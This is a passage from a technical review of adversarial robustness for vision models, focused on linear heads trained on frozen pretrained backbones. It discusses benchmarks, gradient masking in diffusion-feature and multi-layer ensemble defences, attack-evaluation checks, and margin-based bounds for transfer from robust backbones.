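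However, the same procedure worked on both robust backbones. Using their own code, Zhao and Bagchi got a similar result of 52.21% for the robust Swin on Caltech256, even with a head trained on one-step attacks. To explain the gap, bad optimisation would have to ruin all six probes on standard backbones but leave the four on robust backbones mostly intact. This could happen if heads on standard features need much smaller weights, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

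Optimisation does cause serious trouble when the backbone is trainable. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fully finetuned six standard backbones. Networks trained at the full perturbation budget from the start often took many epochs to begin learning the task. On Caltech256 at 4/255, a standard Swin started to improve only around epoch 10 of 50, and on a set of aircraft photographs only after epoch 30.

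To address this, they train on clean data for 12 epochs, increase ε linearly until epoch 37, and then hold it at the target. On Caltech256 at ε = 8/255, this raised a CLIP ViT's clean accuracy from 23.02% to 70.68% and its robust accuracy from 7.29% to 33.70%. They suggest that the schedule leads training to a different local minimum, with a similar adversarial loss but a much lower clean loss.

That explanation can't apply to a linear head on frozen features, because the head's training problem is convex and so has no inferior local minima. Increasing ε gradually might help the head converge faster, but enough training at the final ε should reach the same loss without it. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test heads alone. A better-optimised head might well raise Hua and colleagues' scores to the constant-prediction floor or slightly above it. Reaching the robust ViT's 36% would require robust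 information, and there is no sign of that in the published experiments.

### A benchmark of forty backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* extends the test to 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters, five of which are robust. The researchers trained a linear head on each backbone for each of six small datasets, once with ordinary adversarial training and once with TRADES, for 50 epochs each time. They used ten-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of Hua and colleagues.

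They tested each head on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and noise, and on AutoAttack perturbations in three norms (ℓ∞ at 4/255, ℓ2 at 2 and ℓ1 at 75). According to the appendix, they cycled through the attacks from one image to the next, so they seem to have used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each image. If so, the adversarial scores are higher than the full AutoAttack would give.

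The paper ranks the heads by two totals that mix clean and adversarial accuracy, and doesn't list robust accuracy by type of pretraining. The sum score adds the accuracies, as fractions, over the 30 combinations of dataset and test condition, so its maximum is 30. The Borda score adds the number of places a head ranks above the bottom in each combination. The averages in this table are calculated from the published ranking of all 80 heads.

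| Pretraining | Backbones | Average Borda score | Average sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | 5 | 1,400 | 5.1 |
| Captioned images, then labels | 2 | 790 | 6.2 |
| Captioned images (CLIP) | 3 | 730 | 5.4 |
| Labels, in several stages | 6 | 690 | 4.9 |
| Labels, in one stage | 20 | 570 | 3.1 |
| Images without labels | 4 | 470 | 2.7 |

Robust backbones have by far the highest Borda scores and take the top eight places, but they don't lead on the sum score. The sum is a poor guide to adversarial robustness because clean images and common corruptions can contribute up to 12 points, and no head scored more than 9.13 in total. EVA02-B, the standard backbone with the highest sum, could have earned all of its 8.11 points without classifying any attacked images correctly.

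By Borda score, the best standard backbone is EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, whose two heads ranked 9th and 10th with sum scores of 0.98 and 0.54. A head that always predicted the same class would score about 0.55 on these six datasets if the classes were balanced, so the head that scored 0.54 did no better than guessing, yet it outranked the heads on every other standard backbone.

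It can't have gained many places on clean images, where guessing is nearly always the worst strategy, so it must have gained them under attack. Most of the other standard backbones' heads must therefore have done even worse than guessing there. This is consistent with Hua and colleagues, who found scores below the constant-prediction floor, and it covers far more architectures at a smaller budget.

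Some heads on robust backbones also did suspiciously badly in the benchmark. The robust ViT-B came 46th and 54th, with sum scores of 1.45 and 1.74. Even if all of the 1.45 came from clean images, clean accuracy would average only 24%, whereas Hua and colleagues' heads on a different robust ViT-B had about 80% on their datasets. Poor tuning is a likely cause, because every configuration got the same 140 minutes of hyperparameter search and large networks therefore got fewer trials. A single low score in this ranking is thus weak evidence against a backbone.

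After all layers were finetuned for 50 epochs, the top-ranked backbone was ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network with standard pretraining, with a sum score of 19.79. The best robust backbone ranked ninth. Standard pretraining can thus be an excellent starting point for adversarial training, as long as the features are trained too.

### Does larger pretraining help?

CLIP was trained on more than a thousand times as many images as the ImageNet backbones, yet the robust accuracy of its heads was just as close to zero on both datasets. Hua and colleagues concluded that a larger dataset can't replace robust pretraining, partly because CLIP did worse than ImageNet pretraining under full finetuning.

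The finetuning part of that argument has not held up well. With the gradual schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues, the CLIP ViT scored 33.70% on Caltech256, compared with 26.89% for an ImageNet ViT. Robust pretraining still has an advantage. At 4/255 with the same schedule, the ImageNet ViT scored 41.69%, CLIP 46.64% and a robust ViT 57.93%.

CLIP can classify an image by comparing its feature vector with one vector per class, which it computes from a text prompt. Tuning the prompts changes only these class vectors, so it amounts to training a linear head with limited freedom. In *AGC* (2026), adversarial prompt tuning on a standard CLIP ResNet raised average robust accuracy over eight datasets from 0.4% to 2.6%, which is close to the 2.4% or so that always predicting one class would give. Clean accuracy fell from 53.2% to 11.4%.

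Prompt tuning reached 46.4% robust accuracy on an adversarially finetuned CLIP backbone. That figure is probably too high, because it is almost identical to the clean accuracy of 46.5%, which suggests that the attack was weak. The 2.6% is an upper bound on robust accuracy regardless of the attack's strength.

DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, is also heavily pretrained but has little resistance to attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that the smallest DINOv2 model performed well under blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion, but very badly under plain PGD. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as extremely vulnerable even to attacks that only push the features away from their original values, without using a head or a task.

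Larger versions of a backbone may not help either. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the smallest of three DINOv2 backbones kept the most performance under 20-step PGD. But the task was to spot defective objects, and the defence included random shifts at test time, so the result is weak evidence about linear classifiers.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does find a benefit from scale, in a comparison of 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. However, the study used attacks such as random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and style changes. None of them followed the model's gradient, so we can't infer from this trend what would happen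 under PGD.

The choice of pretraining method also seems to matter less than whether the pretraining was adversarial. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight standard ResNet-50 backbones, seven of them trained without labels. With cleanly trained heads on ImageNet, their average accuracy under attack ranged from 32.1% to 40.5%, and the backbone trained with labels reached 34.5%. These figures look high because they average over many attacks, some of which use a single perturbation for all images. Worst-case robust accuracy would be lower.

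Features from image generators also seem to need robust training to be competitive. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* concluded this from a linear probe on a diffusion model.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. The data in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks, even though the examples it gets are clean. Standard pretraining can't achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. But falling short of the optimum is much less severe than the near-zero scores above, and these transformers adapt to a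 task without training a new head.

The question is still open for the newest backbones. No one seems to have published a test of an adversarially trained linear head on DINOv3, and the largest standard backbones in the head-training experiments above have fewer than 100 million parameters.

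## High scores on frozen features that fell under stronger attacks

Three groups have reported high robust accuracy for new heads on backbones trained without adversarial images, but all three used attacks that were too weak for the classifiers they tested. If the scores were right, ordinary training would already produce plenty of robustly useful features, and the near-zero results above would have more to do with how people train heads than with the features themselves.

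A common reason is *gradient masking*, where harmful perturbations exist within the budget but an attacker following the gradient doesn't find them. This can happen when class scores are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, as Croce and Hein found, or when the classifier contains random noise.

### Heads on a frozen diffusion model

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used a diffusion model as a frozen backbone for CIFAR-10. To classify an image $x$, they first add random noise ξ to it:

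$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A larger timestep $t$ means more noise, because it lowers $\bar\alpha_t$. The noisy image passes through the frozen denoising network, and the pooled output of one of its blocks is the feature vector. They trained either a linear head or a single self-attention layer on these features, using only clean images. The table shows some of their results, in percent. APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is a version of PGD with an automatic step size.

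| Head | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t = 10 | 81.00 | 81.27 | 60.64 | 59.55 | 4.00 |
| Linear, t = 30 | 77.00 | 77.35 | 49.19 | 40.93 | 5.00 |
| Attention, t = 50 | 81.00 | 80.96 | 34.05 | 33.40 | 46.00 |
| Attention, t = 90 | 73.00 | 73.79 | 39.43 | 44.38 | 56.00 |

Even in the original paper, the linear heads' accuracy under AutoAttack was below the 10% that a constant prediction would achieve. The case for robust diffusion features therefore rests on the attention heads, whose scores are inconsistent. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than under APGD, but here it is about 12 points higher. Ten-step PGD had almost no effect, leaving all four heads within a point of their clean accuracy. The AutoAttack scores are also all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used only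 100 images and had a standard error of about 5 points.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin retested the attention head at $t = 50$ with an attack that averages over the noise. The head's robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. Yagoda and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

### How random noise misleads a gradient attack

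The classifier draws new noise every time it runs, so an attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most draws. Ordinary PGD uses the gradient from a single draw at each step. If the average gradient for one colour value is 1, and single-draw gradients are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5, a single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. Over ten steps of 2/255, the colour value then moves an average of 3.2/255 in the harmful direction, well short of a limit of 8/255.

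The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation or EOT, averages the gradient over $m$ draws before each step:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x+\delta,\, \xi_i)$$

With 20 draws, the sign in the example is right 81% of the time, and ten steps are more than enough to reach the limit. Each step takes 20 times as much computation.

AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers can also give scores that are too high. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes this to how the code selects samples. Correcting the code lowered measured accuracy by up to 10 points, to about the level found by 20-step PGD with gradients averaged over 10 draws.

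Randomness can also bias a score downwards. Square Attack queries the classifier thousands of times, so if the evaluation counts an image as broken after one wrong answer, a single unlucky draw is enough to count it as broken. The linear heads' scores of 4% and 5% may therefore be somewhat too low.

Another option is to fix the noise, so that the attacker and the test use the same draw. Let $a(x,\xi)$ be 1 if the classifier is right on $x$ with noise ξ, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

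$$\min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[a(x+\delta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\min_{\delta}\, a(x+\delta,\xi)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker has to choose δ before the noise is drawn, while on the right the attacker knows the noise and can choose a different δ for each draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly separates the "bona fide" robustness that remains when the noise is fixed from the robustness due to randomness. The latter may hinder a real attacker, but it isn't evidence of robust features.

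Fixing the noise lowers measured robustness more in some systems than in others. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports a test of DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up images before an ordinary classifier labels them. Fixing DiffPure's noise lowered its measured robustness only from 88% to 67%.

### What the remaining 17.3% could mean

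The retested attention head still scores 7 points above the constant-prediction floor. That margin could be a small amount of real robustness, but 17.3% is an upper bound from what Huang, Chen and Lin call a simple evaluation, and a stronger attack might lower it. Some of the margin may also come from the randomness, because an attacker who averages gradients still can't predict which noise the classifier will draw next.

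Their own linear probe is better evidence about the features. They trained it on features from a different diffusion model and fixed the noise during the attack. It was more robust than an ordinary classifier at small perturbation budgets, but not competitive with an adversarially trained one. The perturbations that fooled it also contained less high-frequency detail than those that fool ordinary classifiers, which is typical of robust models. So diffusion features are probably somewhat robust to very small changes.

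The frozen features show much less sign of robustness at 8/255. Huang, Chen and Lin reached 55.76% robust accuracy when they adversarially trained the diffusion encoder together with a head, so the architecture isn't the obstacle. The comparison is not entirely fair to the frozen features, because both of their heads were trained only on clean images, and an adversarially trained head might do better.

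Yagoda and colleagues also found that scores can rise with more noise. Under 20-step PGD, the attention head scored 2% at $t = 10$, 25% at $t = 30$ and 39% at $t = 90$. Noise could raise scores by drowning out the perturbation, which would be real robustness, or by making the gradient less reliable, and these scores alone can't distinguish the two.

### Linear heads on every layer

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined heads from many layers of one network. They changed the first layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 to accept four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 down to 4 pixels, with random noise and shifts. They finetuned the whole network on clean CIFAR images, froze it, and trained a linear head on each layer's features for one epoch.

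An experiment on how attacks transfer between layers motivated the idea. Perturbations that fooled the last layer left the heads on most earlier layers nearly as accurate as before. An attack aimed at any one head reduced that head's accuracy to zero but mostly affected only nearby layers. The idea is therefore reasonable, because even if every head is fragile, it may be hard to find one perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

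They combine the heads with a rule called CrossMax. If $z_{ic}$ is head $i$'s score for class $c$, the rule computes

$$\hat z_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}, \qquad \tilde z_{ic} = \hat z_{ic} - \max_{i'} \hat z_{i'c}$$

and uses the third-highest $\tilde z_{ic}$ among the heads as the final score for class $c$. The subtractions stop a single head or class from dominating. But they also make life difficult for PGD, because the gradient of each class's score passes through at most two heads: the one in third place and the one with the highest $\hat z_{ic}$. After a step against those heads, a different head may be in third place, and the next gradient can point somewhere else entirely.

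A single network scored 53.12% on CIFAR-10 and 46.29% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack's version for random classifiers at 8/255. Combining three networks raised these scores to 71.88% and 48.16%. Both CIFAR-100 scores would have been remarkable if they had held up, since the best adversarially trained model on the leaderboard at the time scored 42.67%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results for the single CIFAR-10 network should have raised suspicion, because the overall accuracy of 53.12% is higher than the 50.00% and 43.75% they list for the two attacks in the suite. The overall figure seems to come from feeding the attacked images back through the network. If so, the network correctly classified some images with fresh noise after they had fooled it during the attack.

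Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining heads both masked the gradient. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

These figures come from a corrected version. The first version reported accuracies near zero, but its attack had an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round started from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image, so the perturbation could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. Fort also reported a preliminary score above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under attacks that stayed within the budget.

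Fort also objected that some successful attacks within 8/255 change what people see. When shown two attacked images and a short list of classes, a lecture audience made the same mistakes as the model, classifying a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Two images are weak evidence, and such changes can't explain most of the drop on CIFAR-10, because the best adversarially trained models keep about 75% accuracy under attacks with the same limit.

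The corrected CIFAR-10 score is barely above the 10% floor. On CIFAR-100, 13.6% is well above the 1% floor, so some robustness may remain, but it needn't come from the extra heads. The backbone had been finetuned on noisy, multi-resolution images, and its last layer alone scored 25.00% on CIFAR-100 in the original evaluation.

In a smaller experiment in the original paper, closer to an ordinary frozen-feature probe, Fort and Lakshminarayanan put linear heads on every layer of a plain ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. With CrossMax, some robust accuracy remained up to 5/255, whereas the last layer alone lost all of it at around 3/255. CrossMax may mask gradients here too, so this modest gain is uncertain.

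They tested for masking by replacing the third-highest score with alternatives. In a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, using the mean instead lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a bigger loss. But both versions still included the random noise, so the comparison couldn't reveal masking caused by the noise.

### Head-only defences on DINO

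Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) got even higher scores in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They froze a small transformer trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and trained heads to sort ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. An ordinary linear head was right on 97.3% of clean images and 0.0% of images perturbed by PGD at ε = 0.03 (almost 8/255).

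They then trained a new head on a mix of clean images and images perturbed in advance against a fixed model. The method comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which used it to train whole networks and notes that later attacks reduced their accuracy. The new head scored 93.3% on clean images and 98.7% on the PGD images.

Those PGD images were made for the old head. Rando and colleagues left recomputing the attacks against the new head to future work. They also tried images made to fool a larger DINO transformer, which lowered accuracy to 66.0%, but that attack didn't target the new head either.

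Another result helps explain how a head can do better on attacked images than on clean ones. A linear head trained only on PGD images got 99.86% of such images right, but only 0.61% of clean images, far below the 11% it would get by guessing. It seems to have learned to read the class from the perturbation, which carries information about the label because PGD uses the true label to decide which way to push the features. An attack on the new head would push them in other directions.

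Rando and colleagues also built a defence from a detector and two heads, one for clean images and one for attacked images. It scored 99.5% on images from the PGD attack but 5.7% on images from the C&W attack, even though both attacks targeted the undefended model.

The same study also trained heads adversarially, recomputing the attacks against the current head. A linear head didn't generalise well, so the study used a network with three hidden layers on the frozen features. This worked for small ε but collapsed as ε grew. That agrees with the near-zero results for adversarially trained heads, even though this head was much more flexible than a linear one.

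### Checks for a frozen-feature score

Some of these problems are visible in the published numbers, without running a new attack. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unmodified image is always within the budget. It also can't rise with ε, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. One of Rando and colleagues' heads scored 90.1% at ε = 0.03 and 98.7% at ε = 0.1, so the second figure overestimates robust accuracy by at least 8.6 points.

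The attack has to target the finished head. If the classifier is randomized, the evaluator should fix the noise to learn about the features, and average gradients over many noise draws to learn about the classifier as deployed. The numbers of draws and attack steps are high enough when increasing them no longer lowers the score.

It also helps to change the loss and include an attack that needs no gradients. Yagoda and colleagues' linear head at $t = 10$ scored 60.64% under 20-step PGD, but 23.92% under C&W, which compares class scores directly, and 4.00% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the head's robustness.

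A very large budget provides a check on the attack, because the maximum possible robust accuracy is known. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all of these grey images the same class, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of always predicting one class. If the measured score is higher than that, the attack is failing. For a head that isn't constant, a good attack should usually bring the score to zero.

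Zhang and colleagues used a more direct test of the attack. The evaluator retrains the last layer so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. The evaluator should also measure each final perturbation against the original image, because a score can be too low if the attack exceeded the budget, as their first version shows.

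## Heads on adversarially trained backbones

A head can be robust without being trained on attacked images. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, heads trained on clean images reached 20% to 47% robust accuracy on robust backbones, while adversarially trained heads on standard backbones stayed below 2%. The robustness of the cleanly trained heads must therefore come from the features.

### The margin argument

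Take a two-class head with score $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$ and labels $y = \pm 1$. Its margin on an image is $y\,s(x)$, which is positive when the head is right. Suppose no allowed perturbation moves the feature vector by more than a distance $r$. The score then changes by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so

$$y\,s(x+\delta) \;\ge\; y\,s(x) - r\|w\|_2$$

If the clean margin is larger than $r\|w\|_2$, meaning that $f(x)$ is further than $r$ from the decision boundary, no allowed perturbation can flip the prediction. This holds for any method of training the head.

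For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$, $f(x) = (2, 1)$ and $y = +1$. The score is 10 and $\|w\|_2$ is 5, so the feature vector is 2 units from the boundary. If the backbone limits the movement of the features to $r = 1.5$, the score can't fall below 2.5. If $r = 4$, it could fall to −10. But a movement of any length along $(4, -3)$ leaves the score at 10, so a head can be robust even when the margin condition fails.

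Adversarial training penalises harmful changes in the original class probabilities rather than minimising $r$ directly. With $K$ classes, these probabilities depend on at most $K-1$ directions in feature space, so for a CIFAR-10 network with hundreds of features, they depend on at most nine. The attacker may still be able to move the features far in other directions, and a head for a new task may need those. So the argument doesn't guarantee that robustness will carry over to new classes.

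### Retraining the last layer of a robust network

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues began this line of work in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). They started from two adversarially trained networks of the same design: Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and their own CIFAR-100 model, which had 22.76% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and trained only those blocks on clean images.

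Retraining only the final blocks did not lower robust accuracy. Retraining only the last linear layer and the preceding batch normalisation even raised it slightly, but unfreezing more blocks made it drop suddenly. On the original task, then, a head trained on clean data was as good as the adversarially trained head it replaced.

They then froze the backbone and trained a linear head on clean images for a new task. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR backbones and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones.

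| Backbone's training data → new task | Standard backbone, clean / robust | Robust backbone, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → other half | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes → same half | 80.20 / 0.00 | 64.96 / 25.16 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 |
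| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 |

The head on the robust backbone was more robust in every comparison, but its clean accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower. Saturated gradients don't explain the difference in robustness. The C&W attack, which avoids them, gave robustness figures within two points of PGD's for the robust CIFAR backbones and slightly higher than PGD's for ImageNet.

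Still, much of the robustness is lost in transfer to a new task. The 17.70% on CIFAR-10 is less than 8 points above the constant-prediction floor. Shafahi and colleagues note that the ImageNet → CIFAR-10 head, at 22.66%, keeps most of its source's roughly 27% robust accuracy, but 27% is much harder to reach with 1,000 classes than 22.66% is with ten. When they adversarially trained whole ResNet-50 networks on the new tasks, they got 53.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.54% on CIFAR-100, about twice what the transferred heads reached.

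They also average the two half-CIFAR-100 results to get 20.51%, and compare this with the 22.76% of the network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. This comparison favors the transferred heads, since each classifies among only 50 classes.

Pretraining without labels transfers at least as well. Kim and colleagues repeated the two transfers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with RoCL and a smaller network. Their heads, trained on clean images, reached 18.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.33% on CIFAR-100, and their clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

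To recover some clean accuracy, Shafahi and colleagues also trained the backbone, but penalised the distance between its features and the original robust features on clean images. With a negligible penalty, the CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 network reached 89.07% clean accuracy but only 0.61% robust accuracy. With a moderate penalty, it reached 79.35% clean accuracy and 17.61% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy is 7 points higher than the frozen backbone's, with almost the same robustness.

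### Deeper heads and small datasets

A linear head on the robust ImageNet backbone fitted only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, so Shafahi and colleagues added hidden layers of 2,048 units to the head. One hidden layer was enough to fit the training set perfectly, but accuracy on new images did not improve without extra regularisation.

Accuracy under PGD rose with depth even on the standard backbone, from 0.03% with one hidden layer to 6.61% with five. This was gradient masking, since the C&W attack reduced the standard backbone's accuracy to 0.00%. The robust backbone remained robust under C&W with more layers.

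Linear heads on robust backbones are most useful when there is little training data. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, the cleanly trained head had better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or adversarial finetuning of the robust ImageNet model. With more images, adversarial finetuning gave more robustness but took three times as long.

### A bound on the loss of robustness

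Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned the margin argument into two theorems. One extends the margin condition to many classes. If the head predicts class $y$, no allowed perturbation can change its prediction as long as

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

for every allowed δ. The right-hand side is the distance from $f(x)$ to the nearest boundary between $y$ and another class. Rescaling the head doesn't change it.

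The other theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss. For cross-entropy and $n$ sample images, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L\Big]-\mathbb{E}[L] \;\le\; 2\max_k\|w_k\|_2\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_\delta\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The average on the right, called the adversarial sensitivity score, is how far an attacker can move the features of a typical image. An experimenter can estimate it without labels, before choosing a task. The two main steps of the proof show that no class score can change by more than $\|w_k\|_2$ times the movement of the features, and that cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in a score. The final term accounts for sampling error.

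The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds $C$ and that the sample is independent of the classifier, so the sample shouldn't include images used to train the head. It makes no assumption about how the backbone was trained. Other losses also work if they are Lipschitz in the scores.

Adversarial training can greatly reduce the sensitivity score. Nern and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes. With a budget of 16/255, the attack moved its features by 23.80 on average after standard training and by 2.29 after adversarial training. Sensitivity scores from different backbones aren't generally comparable, because multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten changes the score without changing the classifier. Here, batch normalisation keeps the features of the two networks on a roughly similar scale.

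They tested both theorems with cleanly trained heads on two adversarially trained backbones. The table shows the sensitivity score, the accuracy in percent, and the share of images that met the margin condition. The attacks were 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and only 1/255 for the ImageNet one. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of six kinds of scenery.

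| Backbone → new task | Sensitivity | Clean / robust | Meet condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 / 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 / 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87 / 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 56.2 |

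The attack never changed the prediction on an image that met the condition. Many images that didn't meet it also kept their predictions, as we'd expect if most of the feature movement is in directions that the head gives little weight. Even the images that met the condition have no formal guarantee of robustness, because PGD may have underestimated the maximum feature movement.

The loss bound is very loose, at 12 to 55 times the measured increase across the six cases. In the first row, the average loss rose by 0.74 under attack, while the bound allows $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$, ignoring sampling error. A bound this loose hardly constrains accuracy, since a loss increase of less than 1 can be enough to flip a prediction.

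The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning sign. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet itself, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where robustness collapsed even at 1/255. This is probably because those images are tiny and look unlike ImageNet photographs once enlarged. Hua and colleagues' cleanly trained heads did better on CIFAR-10 against perturbations eight times as large, but their attacker could only edit the original small image, whereas Nern and colleagues seem to have attacked the enlarged one.

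The first row is directly comparable to the earlier transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is about the same, but robust accuracy is 42.2% instead of 17.70%. Much of the difference probably comes from a better backbone, since the adversarial training recipe was newer. The attack may also have been weaker. Nern and colleagues used steps of 0.7 times the budget because these moved the features furthest, but such large steps may not be the best way to make the head misclassify.

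Their theory also suggests keeping the head's weights small. With a penalty on large weights, the loss increase in the first row fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But shrinking a head's weights lowers the loss increase even if every decision stays the same, so this drop isn't evidence of higher robust accuracy.

Finetuning the whole network on clean images can make it either less or more robust than freezing the backbone. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, clean finetuning reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the ImageNet backbone, it raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, because the frozen ImageNet features were so sensitive on the new images that they had little robustness to lose.

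### Backbones pretrained without labels

Adversarial pretraining without labels targets the feature movement more directly. In RoCL, the attacker perturbs an image so that the network confuses it with a different image, and training then pulls the representations of the clean and perturbed versions together. However, the loss applies to the output of a small extra network that is discarded after pretraining. The attacker may still be able to move the backbone's features in directions that don't change that network's output, and a cleanly trained head might rely on those directions.

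*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) compares cleanly and adversarially trained heads for adversarial versions of SimCLR and EMP-SSL, which learns from many crops of each image. The table lists its CIFAR-10 results alongside those of RoCL and CLAF, which uses labels and comes from *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training*. All attacks were PGD at 8/255.

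| Backbone | Clean head, clean / robust | Adversarial head, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL, ResNet-18 | 83.71 / 40.27 | 80.43 / 47.69 |
| RoCL, ResNet-50 | 85.99 / 43.56 | 80.79 / 45.33 |
| Adversarial SimCLR, ResNet-18 | 84.24 / 1.97 | 72.86 / 16.81 |
| Adversarial EMP-SSL, ResNet-18 | 80.72 / 8.95 | 76.55 / 28.49 |
| CLAF, ResNet-18 | 92.4 / 60.4 | 81.9 / 50.7 |

Adversarially training the head helped on every backbone except CLAF, with gains of 2 to 20 points. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports an additional gain of about 30% on backbones trained on puzzles such as reordering shuffled image patches.

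The adversarial SimCLR and EMP-SSL backbones show that a cleanly trained head can be misleading. With those heads, both scored below 10%, the floor set by constant prediction, but new heads on the same features reached 16.81% and 28.49%. It isn't clear why adversarial SimCLR did so much worse than RoCL, which is based on the same idea. Ghofrani and Jamshidi also ran AutoAttack, but those results are unreliable because EMP-SSL's reported accuracy rose from 23.93% at 4/255 to 26.57% at 8/255, which is impossible for true robust accuracy.

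CLAF is the exception, because adversarial training of the head lowers its robust accuracy by almost 10 points. CLAF pulls attacked images towards other images of the same class, and such tight class clusters could give even a cleanly trained head wide margins. That would explain why adversarial training of the head doesn't help, but not why robust accuracy drops. The adversarial training problem is convex and the cleanly trained head is one of its possible solutions, so a well-trained adversarial head should have at least as low an adversarial loss on the training images as the cleanly trained one.

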